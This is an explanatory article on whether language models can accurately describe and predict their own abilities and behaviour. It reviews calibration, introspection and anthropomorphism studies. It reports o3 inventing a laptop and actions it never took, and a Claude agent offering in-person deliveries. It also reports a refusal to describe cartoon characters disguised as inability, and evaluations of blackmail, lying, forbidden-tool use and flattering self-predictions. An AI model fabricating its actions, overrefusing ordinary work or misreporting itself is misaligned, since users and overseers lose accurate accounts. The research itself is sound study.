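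"I could run experiments if I had a body" fits both tendencies, since it implies that the model has no body and still gives the user an enthusiastic answer. AnthroBench would probably not count it as a claim of embodiment. The human raters who checked the judges' work had instructions to count only statements that imply a trait or ability of the speaker, and to ignore remarks about hypothetical situations. So even if models rarely claim to have a body, they may still often say what they could do with one.

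Further training also gives the assistant stock ways of describing itself. Lu and colleagues asked Gemma 2 27B, an open Google model, to act as a judge and then asked who it was. It called itself "Judge LawBot", an AI designed to emulate a judge. They then altered the network's internal activity to push it away from its usual assistant manner and asked again. This time it described itself as "Not flesh and blood, but forged in the fires of the Legal Forge." The model didn't arrive at either description by assessing how well it could judge a case.

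A trained habit can even override something the network has just worked out. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it confirmed the sum in its private reasoning, began its answer with "No", and then corrected itself. They attribute this to a strong bias towards answering "No" to yes-or-no questions about simple arithmetic. A similar habit could determine whether a model says "I could" or "I cannot" about an experiment it has never tried.

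### Earlier text in the conversation

The network's input includes the conversation so far and any instructions a developer has placed before it. For an experiment with 1,101 participants, Ibrahim and colleagues wrote two sets of instructions for Gemini 1.5 Pro. In one, they told the model that it had a body, could move and could process sensory input, and that it should agree if a user asked it to go for a run. In the other, they told it that it could do none of this and should never imply otherwise. They confirmed that each version behaved as intended. Both versions used the same network and had no body, so the difference in their claims came from the instructions. On a five-point scale of how human-like the model seemed, participants rated the first version 4.00 and the second 3.25.

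The model's own earlier replies are also part of its input. In one sample conversation from AnthroBench, a user who gets anxious at parties asks how the chatbot deals with uncomfortable situations. The chatbot recommends deep breaths, says that this has helped it personally, and says that it steps outside when things get overwhelming. If the user then asks what else it does at parties, the continuation most consistent with those replies is one that also describes a person with a body.

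For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of first appearances came after the first turn. This could happen even if human-like claims don't build up, because four of the five turns come after the first. If a behaviour had the same 10% chance of appearing in every turn, then in the conversations where it appeared at all, it would first appear after the first turn about 76% of the time (1 − 0.1 / (1 − 0.9⁵)). The finding shows that short tests miss many such claims, but it doesn't show that one claim leads to another.

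A second analysis addresses that directly. For each pair of categories A and B, the researchers calculated:

relative transition probability = P(B in the next turn, given A in this turn) − P(B in the next turn, whatever happened in this turn)

A positive value means that B is more likely than usual to follow A. All four categories of human-like behaviour made further human-like behaviour more likely in the next turn, and the effect was especially strong for embodiment and internal states, which were less common to begin with. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a rare claim may set a pattern that the conversation then follows. The study's design could also explain the effect, because the model playing the user had instructions to keep the conversation on its opening question, so a system that claimed a body in one turn often faced more questions about it in the next. Either way, an answer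 late in a long, personal conversation depends on what both sides have already written. Human-like behaviour was most common in conversations about friendship and life coaching, where a question about having a body would also seem natural.

### A blazer and a laptop

Models sometimes claim a body or a physical action without any "if". When Claude Sonnet 4.5 explained why humans crave sugar, it wrote of "our ancestors" and "our bodies", harmlessly implying that it was human. Anthropic reports that during a trial called Project Vend (2025), the vending Claude offered to make deliveries to company employees in person, wearing a blazer and tie. This claim was more serious because anyone who believed it would have waited for someone who didn't exist.

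According to Anthropic, the network draws on characters from its training text, many of them human, and sometimes writes the assistant as if it were literally one of them. A human shopkeeper can offer to deliver an order in person and say what they will be wearing. The offer makes sense for that character, and the detail about clothing makes it more convincing, but neither is evidence of what the system can do.

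OpenAI's o3 gave even more detail about a laptop it claimed to own. Chowdhury and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce reported the case in April 2025. According to Anthropic's account of their work, o3 blamed one copying mistake on a number that had wrapped onto a second line. o3 had no laptop and had copied nothing. An odd detail like the wrapped number is a reason to believe a person's story, because people seldom bother to invent such things, but a language model trained on millions of programmers' complaints can easily produce one.

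o3 reported an action that hadn't happened, but it could write working programs and could have run them if someone had connected it to a computer. The vending Claude claimed an ability it lacked, since it had no means of walking anywhere. An invented action is therefore a reason to distrust a model's account of what it has done, but its abilities still have to be tested.

### Denying abilities that a system has

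Trained ways of talking can also lead a model to understate its abilities. In one conversation that Karami and colleagues studied, a user asked ChatGPT to list the traits of SpongeBob SquarePants and a video game character for an imaginary fight. ChatGPT answered that, as an AI language model, it could not promote violence and would not list the traits. It could easily have described SpongeBob, but it had learned to phrase a refusal as an inability, so a listener who took "I cannot" literally would have underestimated it.

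Developers sometimes have a reason to train a model to deny an ability. For example, a company may want to keep secret its system prompt, the instructions it places before a conversation. It could train the model to say that it doesn't know the instructions or that it can't reveal them. Both answers keep the secret, but the first is false, since the instructions are in the model's input. Anthropic's researchers predict that training a model to give the false answer would make the assistant more willing to lie in general. If they are right, training a model to deny one ability could also make its statements about other abilities less reliable.

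Denials can also become out of date. Suppose a developer trains an assistant to say that it can't do anything physical, and a customer later connects it to a robot arm. Connecting the arm doesn't change the network, so the assistant may go on denying that it can move objects while it is moving them. Such a system would lower the rate at which capable models claim the ability, which is the numerator of the likelihood ratio.

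### True facts that training can teach

Training also teaches models true things about themselves. Most assistants can correctly name their developer and say that they are language models. Anthropic's researchers describe two experiments in which models learned about themselves from written statements. Berglund and colleagues (2023) trained a model on many versions of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German." When they told the model to answer as Pangolin, it answered in German, although they had never shown it an example of Pangolin doing so. Hua and colleagues (2025) trained the model Llama Nemotron on documents stating that it adds type hints, a kind of label, to its Python code only when it is being evaluated. The model then added type hints when it was told, or could work out, that it was being evaluated.

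In these experiments the training text made the statement true because the network could already write German and type hints, and the documents only affected when it did so. A document stating that Pangolin repairs clocks might well get the model to describe itself as a clock repairer, but it wouldn't teach the model to repair clocks. Models can therefore learn reliable facts about their habits from text, but a text's account of their skills is reliable only if its author knew what they could do.

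By the time developers train a model, they know its name, whether it has a body, which kinds of input it accepts and which tools they plan to give it. They may also have tested an earlier version, and could train the final model to report the results. Models also learn about older systems from public text, and Anthropic's researchers say that descriptions of previous chatbots already seem to influence how current assistants present themselves. If news reports have described AI systems operating laboratories, a model trained on them can correctly say that AI systems have done this. But that is a fact about other systems, and researchers have found that models' self-descriptions often fit AI assistants in general about as well as they fit the model itself.

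Training cannot teach a model the result of a test that nobody has run. If no one connected the model, or a closely related one, to a particular robot before training ended, the training data could not include how well it performed. The model has no information about equipment that a customer adds later unless someone describes it in the conversation, and a description of a robot arm doesn't include the model's success rate with it.

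A model might still learn about its abilities from its own successes and failures, if developers reward it for correctly predicting which problems it will solve. Anthropic's researchers wrote in February 2026 that developers train assistants to converse as a helpful, knowledgeable and ethical person would, not to produce text that decodes into the motions of "robotic arms and pistons". An assistant trained only in that way has never moved anything, so it has no physical successes or failures from which to predict how it would do with a body.

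## Whether models know what they can do

Coding is a convenient test of whether language models can predict their own success, because a model can attempt a task immediately and a computer can check the result automatically. Researchers describe a task to a model, ask how likely it is to succeed, and separately have it do the task. If models predict badly even on coding tasks, their predictions about how well they would do in laboratories they have never operated deserve little trust.

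### Overconfidence and discrimination

Predictions can be too high or too low on average. They can also fail to separate the tasks a model will pass from the tasks it will fail. Overconfidence measures the first error:

overconfidence = average predicted probability of success − share of tasks passed

Discrimination is the ability to avoid the second error. Researchers usually measure it with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which has a simple interpretation:

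AUROC = probability that a randomly chosen passed task received a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failed task, with ties counting as half

Suppose a model predicts its probability of success as 0.9 and 0.8 on two tasks that it passes, and 0.85 and 0.7 on two that it fails. Its average prediction is 0.8125 and its pass rate is 0.5, so its overconfidence, the difference between them, is 0.31. There are four ways to pair a passed task with a failed one. The passed task has the higher prediction in three of them, and the exception is 0.8 against 0.85. The AUROC is therefore 0.75, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

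Subtracting 0.31 from every prediction would remove the overconfidence and leave the AUROC at 0.75. A model that predicted 0.5 for all four tasks would have no overconfidence, but its AUROC would be 0.5. Someone who knows how overconfident a model is can correct for it, but if the model gives every task the same prediction, no such correction can separate the tasks it can do from the ones it can't.

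A model that only says "I could do it" gives less information than one that gives a number. Suppose the model in the example says this whenever its prediction is at least 0.8. It then says so on both of the tasks it passes and one of the two it fails, which gives a likelihood ratio of 2. With a threshold of 0.6, it says so on all four tasks and the ratio falls to 1. A model can therefore have fairly good discrimination and still make uninformative statements because it says yes too readily.

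### Predictions before and during coding tasks

Saurav Kadavath and co-authors showed in 2022 that language models can predict which questions they will answer correctly. They called this prediction P(IK), the "probability that I know". The Situational Awareness Dataset, which Rudolf Laine and co-authors published in 2024, tested more broadly what models know about their identity, abilities and circumstances. But knowing a fact is different from completing a task, and in many later studies researchers asked a model how confident it was only after it had answered.

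In the first experiment of *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) showed models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families 1,140 short Python tasks. Before the models attempted the tasks, the researchers asked them for the probability of solving each one in a single attempt, and warned that failing after a confident prediction would be a very serious mistake. They switched off private reasoning in the models that have it, because those models could otherwise have solved the task before predicting.

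Every model overestimated its success rate, but most distinguished tasks they would pass from tasks they would fail better than chance (AUROC above 0.5). Among Claude models, the more capable ones were steadily less overconfident and seemed to distinguish the tasks better. Llama and GPT models showed no such trend, though several of them distinguished the tasks better than most Claude models did.

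The second experiment penalized failure. A model was offered nine coding contracts in a row and could decline any of them. Each contract it accepted paid $1 for correct code and charged $1 for incorrect code. The researchers drew the contracts from 271 tasks that every model had passed and 193 that every model had failed. Each model went through all 2⁹ = 512 possible sequences of the two kinds of task. Accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, the same as declining them all. Perfect predictions would earn an average of 50 cents per contract, or $4.50 over the nine.

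The model's earlier contracts, code and results stayed in the conversation, and it was instructed to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and roughly broke even. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted fewer contracts over time, was accepting about half by the fifth, and made a profit. Its AUROC didn't improve, so it earned more by accepting fewer contracts, not by getting better at telling the two kinds of task apart. Other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also became much more profitable, but every model's average prediction stayed above 50% to the end.

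The choice of tasks limits what this experiment can show about self-knowledge. All the models had passed the same 271 tasks and failed the same 193, so a model could have done well by judging how hard a task is for language models in general, without knowing anything specific to itself.

Barkan and colleagues also checked whether the models acted on their predictions. A rational contractor accepts a contract when its predicted chance of success is above some threshold p, at which accepting and declining are equally attractive:

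p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

Here w is the contractor's profit so far, in dollars, and u is the value it puts on having that much. Someone who cares only about average profit has a threshold of 50%. A threshold of 70% means losing a dollar is about 2.3 times as bad as gaining one is good (0.7/0.3). The models followed such thresholds very consistently, and all were risk-averse. Their decisions were roughly rational given their predictions, but they earned less than they could have because the predictions were too high.

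The researchers take this as evidence that models report their confidence reliably, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because the model wrote its prediction and then its decision in the same reply. A model that has just written "30%" is likely to refuse whether or not the number reflects anything else about the model.

The third experiment used 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which a model works through many steps to fix a reported fault in a software project. Five OpenAI models and five Claude models could each make up to 70 tool calls per task, and after every call they estimated their chance of success. Most models' estimates didn't improve as they worked, although the researchers had expected them to as the models became familiar with the task. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. The Sonnet models quickly gained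 confidence on tasks that they went on to solve, which at first improved their discrimination. Their confidence on the other tasks then slowly caught up, and the improvement disappeared. Models with private reasoning did no better than models without it.

Barkan and colleagues did not test people for comparison, but they cite Cash and co-authors (2025), who found that language models predicted their own success on trivia and on interpreting drawings about as well as people did, or better. A model's overconfidence therefore doesn't show that its predictions about itself are less accurate than a person's would be.

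### Agents that review their own work

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues ran a similar test on harder software tasks in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026). They gave GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where a typical solution changes about 107 lines across four files. For each model, a second agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success. Before the work, this agent could read the project's files but couldn't run or change any code. Afterwards, it could also see the proposed solution. In a third condition, which the researchers call adversarial, they told it to look for bugs in the solution before estimating.

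| Model | Actual success | Predicted before the work | Predicted after an ordinary review | Predicted after a search for bugs | AUROC in the three conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% | 0.62, 0.58, 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% | 0.53, 0.51, 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% | 0.64, 0.55, 0.64 |

Gemini's estimates before the work barely distinguished one task from another. Even after seeing the solutions, it predicted a 77% success rate, when the actual rate was 22%. Across all models and conditions, 62% of predictions on failed tasks put the chance of success at 70% or higher, while only 11% of predictions on passed tasks put it below 30%.

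All three models were slightly better at telling successes from failures before the work than after an ordinary review, although the review gave them more information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible solution distracts the model from the difficulty of the task. One agent gave a 45% chance of success beforehand because it doubted that anyone could find the exact name of a browser setting without outside help. The reviewing agent saw a tidy solution and gave 82%, but the solution failed. With only 100 tasks, though, the differences in AUROC could be due to chance. The 95% interval for GPT-5.2-Codex before the work runs from 0.50 to 0.75, so even the better scores may not beat guessing by much.

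Searching for bugs reduced overconfidence in all three models. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its predictions by similar amounts for solutions that worked (about 11 points) and solutions that didn't (12 points), and a simple mathematical correction to its ordinary predictions gave better-calibrated numbers. Gemini and Claude lowered their predictions more for the failures, by 18 points against 5 for Gemini and 16 against 8 for Claude. This suggests that they were finding real faults, but neither model's difference was statistically significant, so both could be chance. In one of these reviews, an agent found that a new data field would never reach the user and gave the solution a 25% chance of working, where an ordinary reviewer had given it 85%.

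Asking several models doesn't correct for overconfidence. In 87% of cases, all three models made the same prediction before work began about whether a task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. A preference for their own work doesn't explain the overconfidence either. GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own solutions 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini rated GPT's solutions 19 points higher than its own, and both models were overconfident about both sets of solutions.

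Kaddour and colleagues also asked for estimates a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through. Claude Opus 4.5's average confidence fell from 58% to 17%, whereas Barkan and colleagues had found that confidence rose in Claude Sonnet models. The studies used different models, and in the newer study a separate agent read the unfinished work and was told to look for signs of confusion, which may have encouraged doubt. Confidence fell by about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed, so the drop was nearly useless for predicting which tasks would fail.

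### Tests on models of 2026

In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked models to estimate in advance how well they would do on two sets of tasks carried out by typing commands into a computer terminal. They compared GLM-5.2, a leading open model, with two small models of about 9 billion parameters, and gave each model 32 attempts at every task. GLM-5.2 was overconfident by 13 points on the easier set and 15 on the harder one, Tmax-9B by 22 and 24, and Qwen3.5-9B by 38 and 41.

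Models' predictions of their own success may reveal little about which model can do a task. In one example, a task about a web server, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B each predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of its 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. The predictions were much better on another task, where GLM-5.2 predicted 96% and succeeded 29 times, while Qwen3.5-9B predicted 18% and succeeded once.

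The small model was poor at judging its finished work even on that second task, where it rated 31 of its 32 attempts as successful. Across the easier set, a typical Qwen3.5-9B attempt succeeded 42% of the time, and at least one of its 32 attempts succeeded on 85% of tasks. When the model had to pick its best attempt, it picked a successful one on only 54% of tasks, while GLM-5.2 picked one from the same attempts on 65%. A system working alone would lose much of the benefit of repeated attempts if it couldn't recognise the good ones.

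An unsupervised agent also benefits from knowing how much of its budget a task will take. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) replayed records of agents' work and repeatedly asked the same model how much more of the budget it would need, or whether the task had become impossible. They tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on box-pushing puzzles, web searches, software repairs and running a warehouse. On every kind of task, every model underestimated how much more it would need more often than it overestimated it. In runs that eventually failed, models that had used 60% of the budget still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time. Success at the tasks was only weakly correlated with success at these predictions (about 0.35), so a more capable agent isn't necessarily a better judge of its prospects.

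When models estimate how long they will take, they tend to err in the other direction. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026), Garikaparthi found that GPT-5's typical estimate of how long it would take to answer was about six times too long, and GPT-4o's was nearly four times too long. He argues that models have learned from text how long such work takes people but have no experience of their own speed. He also gave GPT-5 pairs of tasks in which the one labelled harder took less time, and it identified the slower task in only 2 of 11 pairs. It seems to have inferred duration from apparent difficulty.

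Newer models do better but are still far from accurate. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1 to forecast how long they would need for each of 222 tasks, then timed them without a limit. Each model's median forecast was 15 minutes, but the median run took 10 minutes for Astra, 6 for Sol and 13 for Fable. Most forecasts were too long, and they were typically off by a factor of 2.9 for Astra, 3.8 for Sol and 2.6 for Fable. But forecasts rose roughly in proportion to actual times, so much of Sol's error was a consistent overestimate that a user could correct. In a preliminary test, Sol and the earlier Claude Fable 5 predicted that a skilled person would need three to four times as long as the models themselves, which suggests that some models no longer simply give the time a human would take.

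The models were better at estimating how long a finished task had taken, as long as they could see timestamps and other clues in the record. Sol was typically off by 7% with these clues, and by a factor of more than five when Ofengenden and Andriushchenko removed them. The accurate estimates came from reading the record, and a model has no such record to read when asked about a body it has never had.

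### Extending the results to experiments with a body

Experiments with a body differ from nearly all of these tests because a chat model can't attempt one when it makes the prediction, and because the work resembles its training much less than coding does. Its training text includes enormous numbers of programs and people's complaints about which problems are hard. It also includes written methods for experiments, but these usually leave out how a hand keeps a pipette steady.

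Still, there are good reasons to expect overconfidence to carry over. It appeared in every model these studies tested for success on coding or terminal tasks, across several developers and several years. *From Language to Action* (Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues, 2026) found that models steering a simulated household robot also sometimes reported success after failing. A model that overestimates itself at the work it has practised most seems unlikely to be accurate about work it has never done.

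Some discrimination between easy and hard tasks may also carry over, because models' predictions do vary with difficulty. Tmax-9B's average prediction was about 77% on the easier of the two terminal sets and about 56% on the harder one. Its success rates were 55% and 32%, so it was overconfident by a similar amount on both. A model might similarly give a lower prediction for growing a protein crystal than for measuring the acidity of vinegar. Much of any experiment is also planning, calculation and writing code, and the existing results apply fairly directly to those parts.

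The argument against extending the results to physical work is stronger for discrimination than for overconfidence. Models may be judging tasks by how difficult their descriptions sound, which works for code because programmers have written so much about which tasks are difficult. In physical work, the description can mislead. "Pick up the wet glass slide" sounds simpler than "calculate a serial dilution", but a language model can do the calculation in text and may be unable to get a robot to hold the slide. GPT-5's errors about time show what can happen when a task's apparent difficulty is misleading.

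The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) leaves open whether models know about their own thinking or are simulating memorised patterns. A model's predictions about whether it will fix a software fault can be useful either way. The difference matters much more when a model predicts what it could do with a new body, because memorised patterns can help only where people have already written about something similar.

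The size of a model's overconfidence may change from one kind of task to another. It ranged from 13 to 41 points among three models doing terminal tasks, and from 34 to 55 points among three models reviewing their own software repairs. Subtracting one of these figures from a model's prediction about a laboratory would not reliably correct the prediction. An assistant trained to deny physical abilities might even underestimate what it could do with a well-designed robot. The studies of cost and time show that models can be too optimistic about one part of a task and too pessimistic about another.

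When a model predicts how well it will do on a coding task, the task is definite and the tools are known. A model that says it could run experiments if it had a body specifies neither the task nor the tools, so its claim might be true in one laboratory but not in another.

Developers may be able to improve such predictions once a model has equipment to practise with. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), researchers rewarded agents in text-based simulated worlds for stating confidence that matched the eventual results. The agents learned to recognise earlier which tasks they would fail, without becoming worse at the tasks, but they didn't learn to tell which attempts at a given task would fail. Results from a third environment, a simulated online shop, were inconclusive because the agents succeeded too rarely to provide enough informative tasks. A model newly connected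 to an unfamiliar robot could have the same problem, since it may fail at nearly everything at first.

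## Whether models can predict what they would do

When someone asks a model what it would do in a laboratory, the model has to predict its own behaviour in a situation it has never been in. Researchers can test this kind of prediction with ordinary text. They describe an input and ask the model what its response would be like, then give it that input in a separate conversation and compare the response with the prediction. In many of these tests the response is a single word or number, which should be much easier to predict than success at a long coding task.

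### Training models to predict their own answers

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) defines introspection as a model's access to facts about itself that nobody could derive from its training data. One example is the report "I am bad at 3-digit multiplication". If true, this report could be introspective, unless developers had marked the model's multiplications wrong many times during training, because another model could then reach the same conclusion from that data. Similarly, "I could run experiments" may not be introspective, because a model might write it after reading about other AI systems.

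The researchers studied GPT-4o, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 70B. In a typical question, they asked the model to suppose that it had to continue the sequence 1, 4, 6, and to say whether its answer would be even or odd. In other questions, they asked for the second letter of its response, or whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. They asked for a property of the response because a model could give the response itself just by ignoring the word "suppose". They didn't let the models write out any reasoning first.

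Before training, the models predicted their own behaviour about as well as someone who always guesses the most common answer. The researchers then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, taken from six datasets, and tested it on six others. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

Patterns in the training examples might explain that improvement, so Binder and colleagues also trained a second model on the same record of the first model's behaviour. Llama predicted its own responses with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, trained on Llama's record, predicted them with 31.8%. GPT-4o predicted its own responses with 49.4% accuracy, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's with 36.6%. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples, so more examples didn't close the gap. GPT-3.5 had an advantage of only 0.8 points when predicting itself.

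After training on its own behaviour, Llama also became better at predicting how likely each result was, although the training examples gave only the most likely one. If a model that has to name an animal writes "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, a perfect prediction would give the second letter "a" a probability of 70%. Llama's average error in such predictions fell from 23.0 to 8.7, whereas training a model on another model's behaviour reduced the error only to 21.3.

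In another experiment, the researchers changed a model's behaviour and checked whether its predictions changed too. They further trained the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself, using 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and no questions about the model itself. This also changed its answers to prompts outside the new training data. On those prompts, its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%.

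Binder and colleagues suggest that the models may be simulating themselves. Given the words "Near the summits of Mount", a network might internally predict "Fuji" as its next word and then extract the second letter, "u". This would explain why the models failed to beat simple guessing at predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of a story's main character or the length of their response. A network writes a long response over many steps and probably can't simulate them all before its first word. A week of laboratory work takes much longer than writing a film review, and much of what happens depends on equipment outside the network.

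Llama also had no advantage in predicting itself on a question about character. The researchers trained Llama and GPT-4o to predict whether Llama would change its answer when a user replied "Are you sure?" Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%. Learning to predict their own responses didn't make the models consistently better at other tests of self-knowledge, apart from one task that closely resembled the training.

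*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raises a more basic objection. If two models learned from different data, one may predict itself better than the other model predicts it simply because the models differ, without any introspection. Testing each pair in both directions rules out that one model is just a better predictor, but not that each model most readily produces its own kind of answer.

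### Learned habits and planted thoughts

Binder's models had been trained to answer questions about themselves. Jan Betley and co-authors reported in 2025 that models can sometimes describe their behaviour without such training. They trained models on examples of a behaviour, such as writing insecure code, and the models could then describe it, for instance by stating "The code I write is insecure". *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) reports that Wang and co-authors later found that models are much worse at describing a behaviour that appears only in response to a narrow trigger, such as a rare string of characters.

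Betley's result is good evidence that a model's statements about itself can depend on what it does, but only for habits that training has repeatedly reinforced.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether Claude models can report an internal state that researchers plant. He recorded the network's activity for a concept, such as text in capital letters, added that activity during a different conversation, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time when he added the activity at the right place and strength. Sometimes the model reported the injected thought before writing anything that could have revealed the concept. Lindsey stresses that models usually fail the test and may invent the other details in their reports. A planted concept is active in the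 network while the model answers, but there is no reason to think that an untried skill with a robot arm would be.

### Predicting behaviour across many situations

People who ask a model what it would do usually want to know how it tends to behave, not the second letter of its next word. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested models' predictions of their behavior on nine evaluations. One measures how often a model gives up a correct answer when a user disagrees. Four others measure discrimination in decisions about loans, jobs and parole; choosing an answer the model believes is wrong because it earns more points; using forbidden tools under pressure; and lying under pressure. Two more use the same recorded conversations, in which the model works as an airline's agent and can break company policy or hand the customer over to a person. The eighth puts the model in scenarios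 where it can blackmail someone, leak secrets or let someone die. The ninth, called Capability, measures how many exam questions the model gets right.

The study's twelve entries came from six companies. Six entries were small or medium-sized models, including Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5.4 nano. The other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each tested twice, once with private reasoning switched off and once with a little.

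Blandfort and Pawar measured a rate for each of several conditions in every evaluation. In the test of giving in to users, each condition is an exam subject, and the rate is the share of correct answers the model abandons. Each prediction method estimates the rate for every condition. Its score is the correlation between predicted and measured rates, which is 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. A model that predicts 0% for every subject scores 0, because its predictions don't show where it is more likely to give in.

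Even a perfect predictor wouldn't reach a correlation of 1, because a rate measured on 20 questions is partly chance. The researchers simulated repeated measurements to estimate a noise ceiling, the highest correlation that chance variation allows. They left out cases with too little reliable variation to predict. For example, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 never took the harmful action in the blackmail scenarios, so their rates didn't differ between those scenarios.

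The researchers chose the wording of their questions using one part of the data and wrote down what they expected to find. They then scored the remaining part, the frozen test split, once. They did this to avoid choosing whichever method happened to give a striking result. The blackmail evaluation had no data for choosing the wording, so they reused settings from the other evaluations. Of 13 expectations, nine held exactly as written, one held partly and three failed.

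The table gives the average correlation with behaviour over all nine evaluations, and the correlation on Capability alone.

| Source of the prediction | All nine evaluations | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| The model's self-report, from a description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.06 |
| The generic-agent question, from the same description | +0.16 | +0.10 |
| The model's self-prediction after seeing its results on other conditions | +0.19 | +0.10 |
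| A separate model's prediction from those same results | +0.28 | +0.19 |
| The model's self-prediction after seeing the exact test items | +0.24 | +0.43 |
| The generic-agent question with the exact test items | +0.28 | +0.40 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, with the exact test items | +0.35 | +0.62 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | +0.53 | +0.83 |

The plain self-reports were almost useless for telling where a model was more likely to behave in a certain way, with a correlation of +0.04. Showing the model the exact items raised the correlation to +0.24, still less than a third of the typical noise ceiling.

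The generic-agent question asks what capable AI agents in general would do, instead of what "you" would do. If models had useful knowledge about themselves in particular, switching to this question should have made their predictions worse. With the exact items shown, the generic-agent question scored +0.28 and the question about the model itself scored +0.24, a difference that could easily be chance. Models' answers also correlated almost as well with other models' behaviour (+0.25) as with their own (+0.27).

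The description in the generic-agent question still addressed the model as "you", so the model could have imagined itself in the situation and reported the result as what agents do. Blandfort and Pawar tested this by rewriting the descriptions in the third person. With the exact items shown, the question about the model then scored +0.37 and the generic-agent question +0.38, on the part of the data they used to choose methods.

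Models weren't especially good at using their own records either. When Claude Sonnet 4 read a model's results on other conditions, it predicted that model better than the model predicted itself. This could mean that Claude Sonnet 4 is better at reading results, so the researchers also had each of the small models read every small model's record. On average, a model predicted no better from its own record (+0.24) than from another's (+0.25).

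Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models describe themselves by applying a theory of how AI assistants behave, probably learned from text about assistants.

Observing a model in imitation scenarios wasn't a reliable substitute for asking it what it would do. When another model wrote the scenarios from a description, the tested model's behaviour in them had an average correlation of only +0.14 with its behaviour in the real evaluation. The method worked well for the blackmail scenarios (+0.56), but the correlation there fell to +0.27 when the scenario writer could see the real prompts, because the writer copied their format without recreating the pressure that led models to misbehave. A simulated laboratory could have a similar problem if it looks like the real one but leaves out what makes the work difficult.

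### A bias towards flattering answers

Asking about "you" did consistently make the answers more flattering. On six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models working from a description predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The difference was 9 points when they could see the exact items. On Capability, where a high rate is good, models predicted higher rates for themselves than for other agents, so the effect wasn't just a preference for low numbers.

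The wording of the question partly explains this. "Would you do it?" invites a statement of policy, such as "I would not", while a question about agents in general invites an estimate of how often it happens. In one comparison, 72% of answers about the model itself were exactly zero, against 49% of answers about agents in general. More detailed descriptions could increase the denials. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite predicted that it would choose the higher-scoring wrong answer about 75% of the time, but that figure fell to 0% when the description spelled out that it would be picking a wrong answer for points.

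Blandfort and Pawar added the comparison between "you" and agents in general after seeing the test results, so it is weaker evidence than the analyses they planned in advance. If the bias is real, it should make models more likely to say they could run experiments, since that ability reflects well on them.

### Larger models and further training

The leading models in the study weren't clearly better at describing themselves than the small and medium-sized ones. On the four evaluations that allowed a fair comparison, their self-reports scored 0.02 higher (95% interval −0.12 to +0.17), so the study doesn't rule out a modest improvement. Across all twelve entries, those that answered more exam questions correctly also tended to give better self-reports, but this could also be chance (p ≈ 0.12). When shown the exact items, the leading models did as well when asked about agents in general as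 when asked about themselves. Any gain from scale therefore seems to come from a better understanding of AI assistants in general.

Blandfort and Pawar next tried to teach four models about themselves by training them on their own measured behaviour. The behaviour was a tendency to say yes regardless of the question. They measured it by comparing questions in which "yes" affirms a behaviour with questions in which "no" does:

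acquiescence gap = rate of affirming when "yes" affirms − rate of affirming when "no" affirms

All four models became much better at predicting their own gaps. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, the correlation rose from −0.17 to about +0.7. But the training also changed how the models answered the questions, by an average of 0.27 in Llama 3.3 70B and 0.05 in Gemma 4 31B. The same parameters produce both a model's behaviour and its statements about that behaviour, so training that improves the statements can also change the behaviour. The trained model's statements may then describe how it behaved before training. The correlation between a model's predictions and its old behaviour differed from the correlation with its new behaviour by 0.20 for Llama and by less than 0.01 for Gemma.

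Developers could measure the new behaviour and train the model again, but that might also change the behaviour. They would need to reach a fixed point, where training the model on a record of its behaviour leaves that behaviour unchanged. Gemma nearly reached this point after one round.

The training also had a narrow effect. When the researchers repeated the training from *Looking Inward*, Llama's accuracy at predicting its response to a single prompt rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the score for its self-reports about behaviour across situations barely changed, from +0.18 to +0.19. Blandfort and Pawar suggest, as an interpretation, that a network's next response is already taking shape in its internal activity while it reads the prompt, so training only has to teach it to report what is there, whereas a rate over many situations isn't present in that activity at any one moment. The same would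 presumably be true of a success rate over many experiments.

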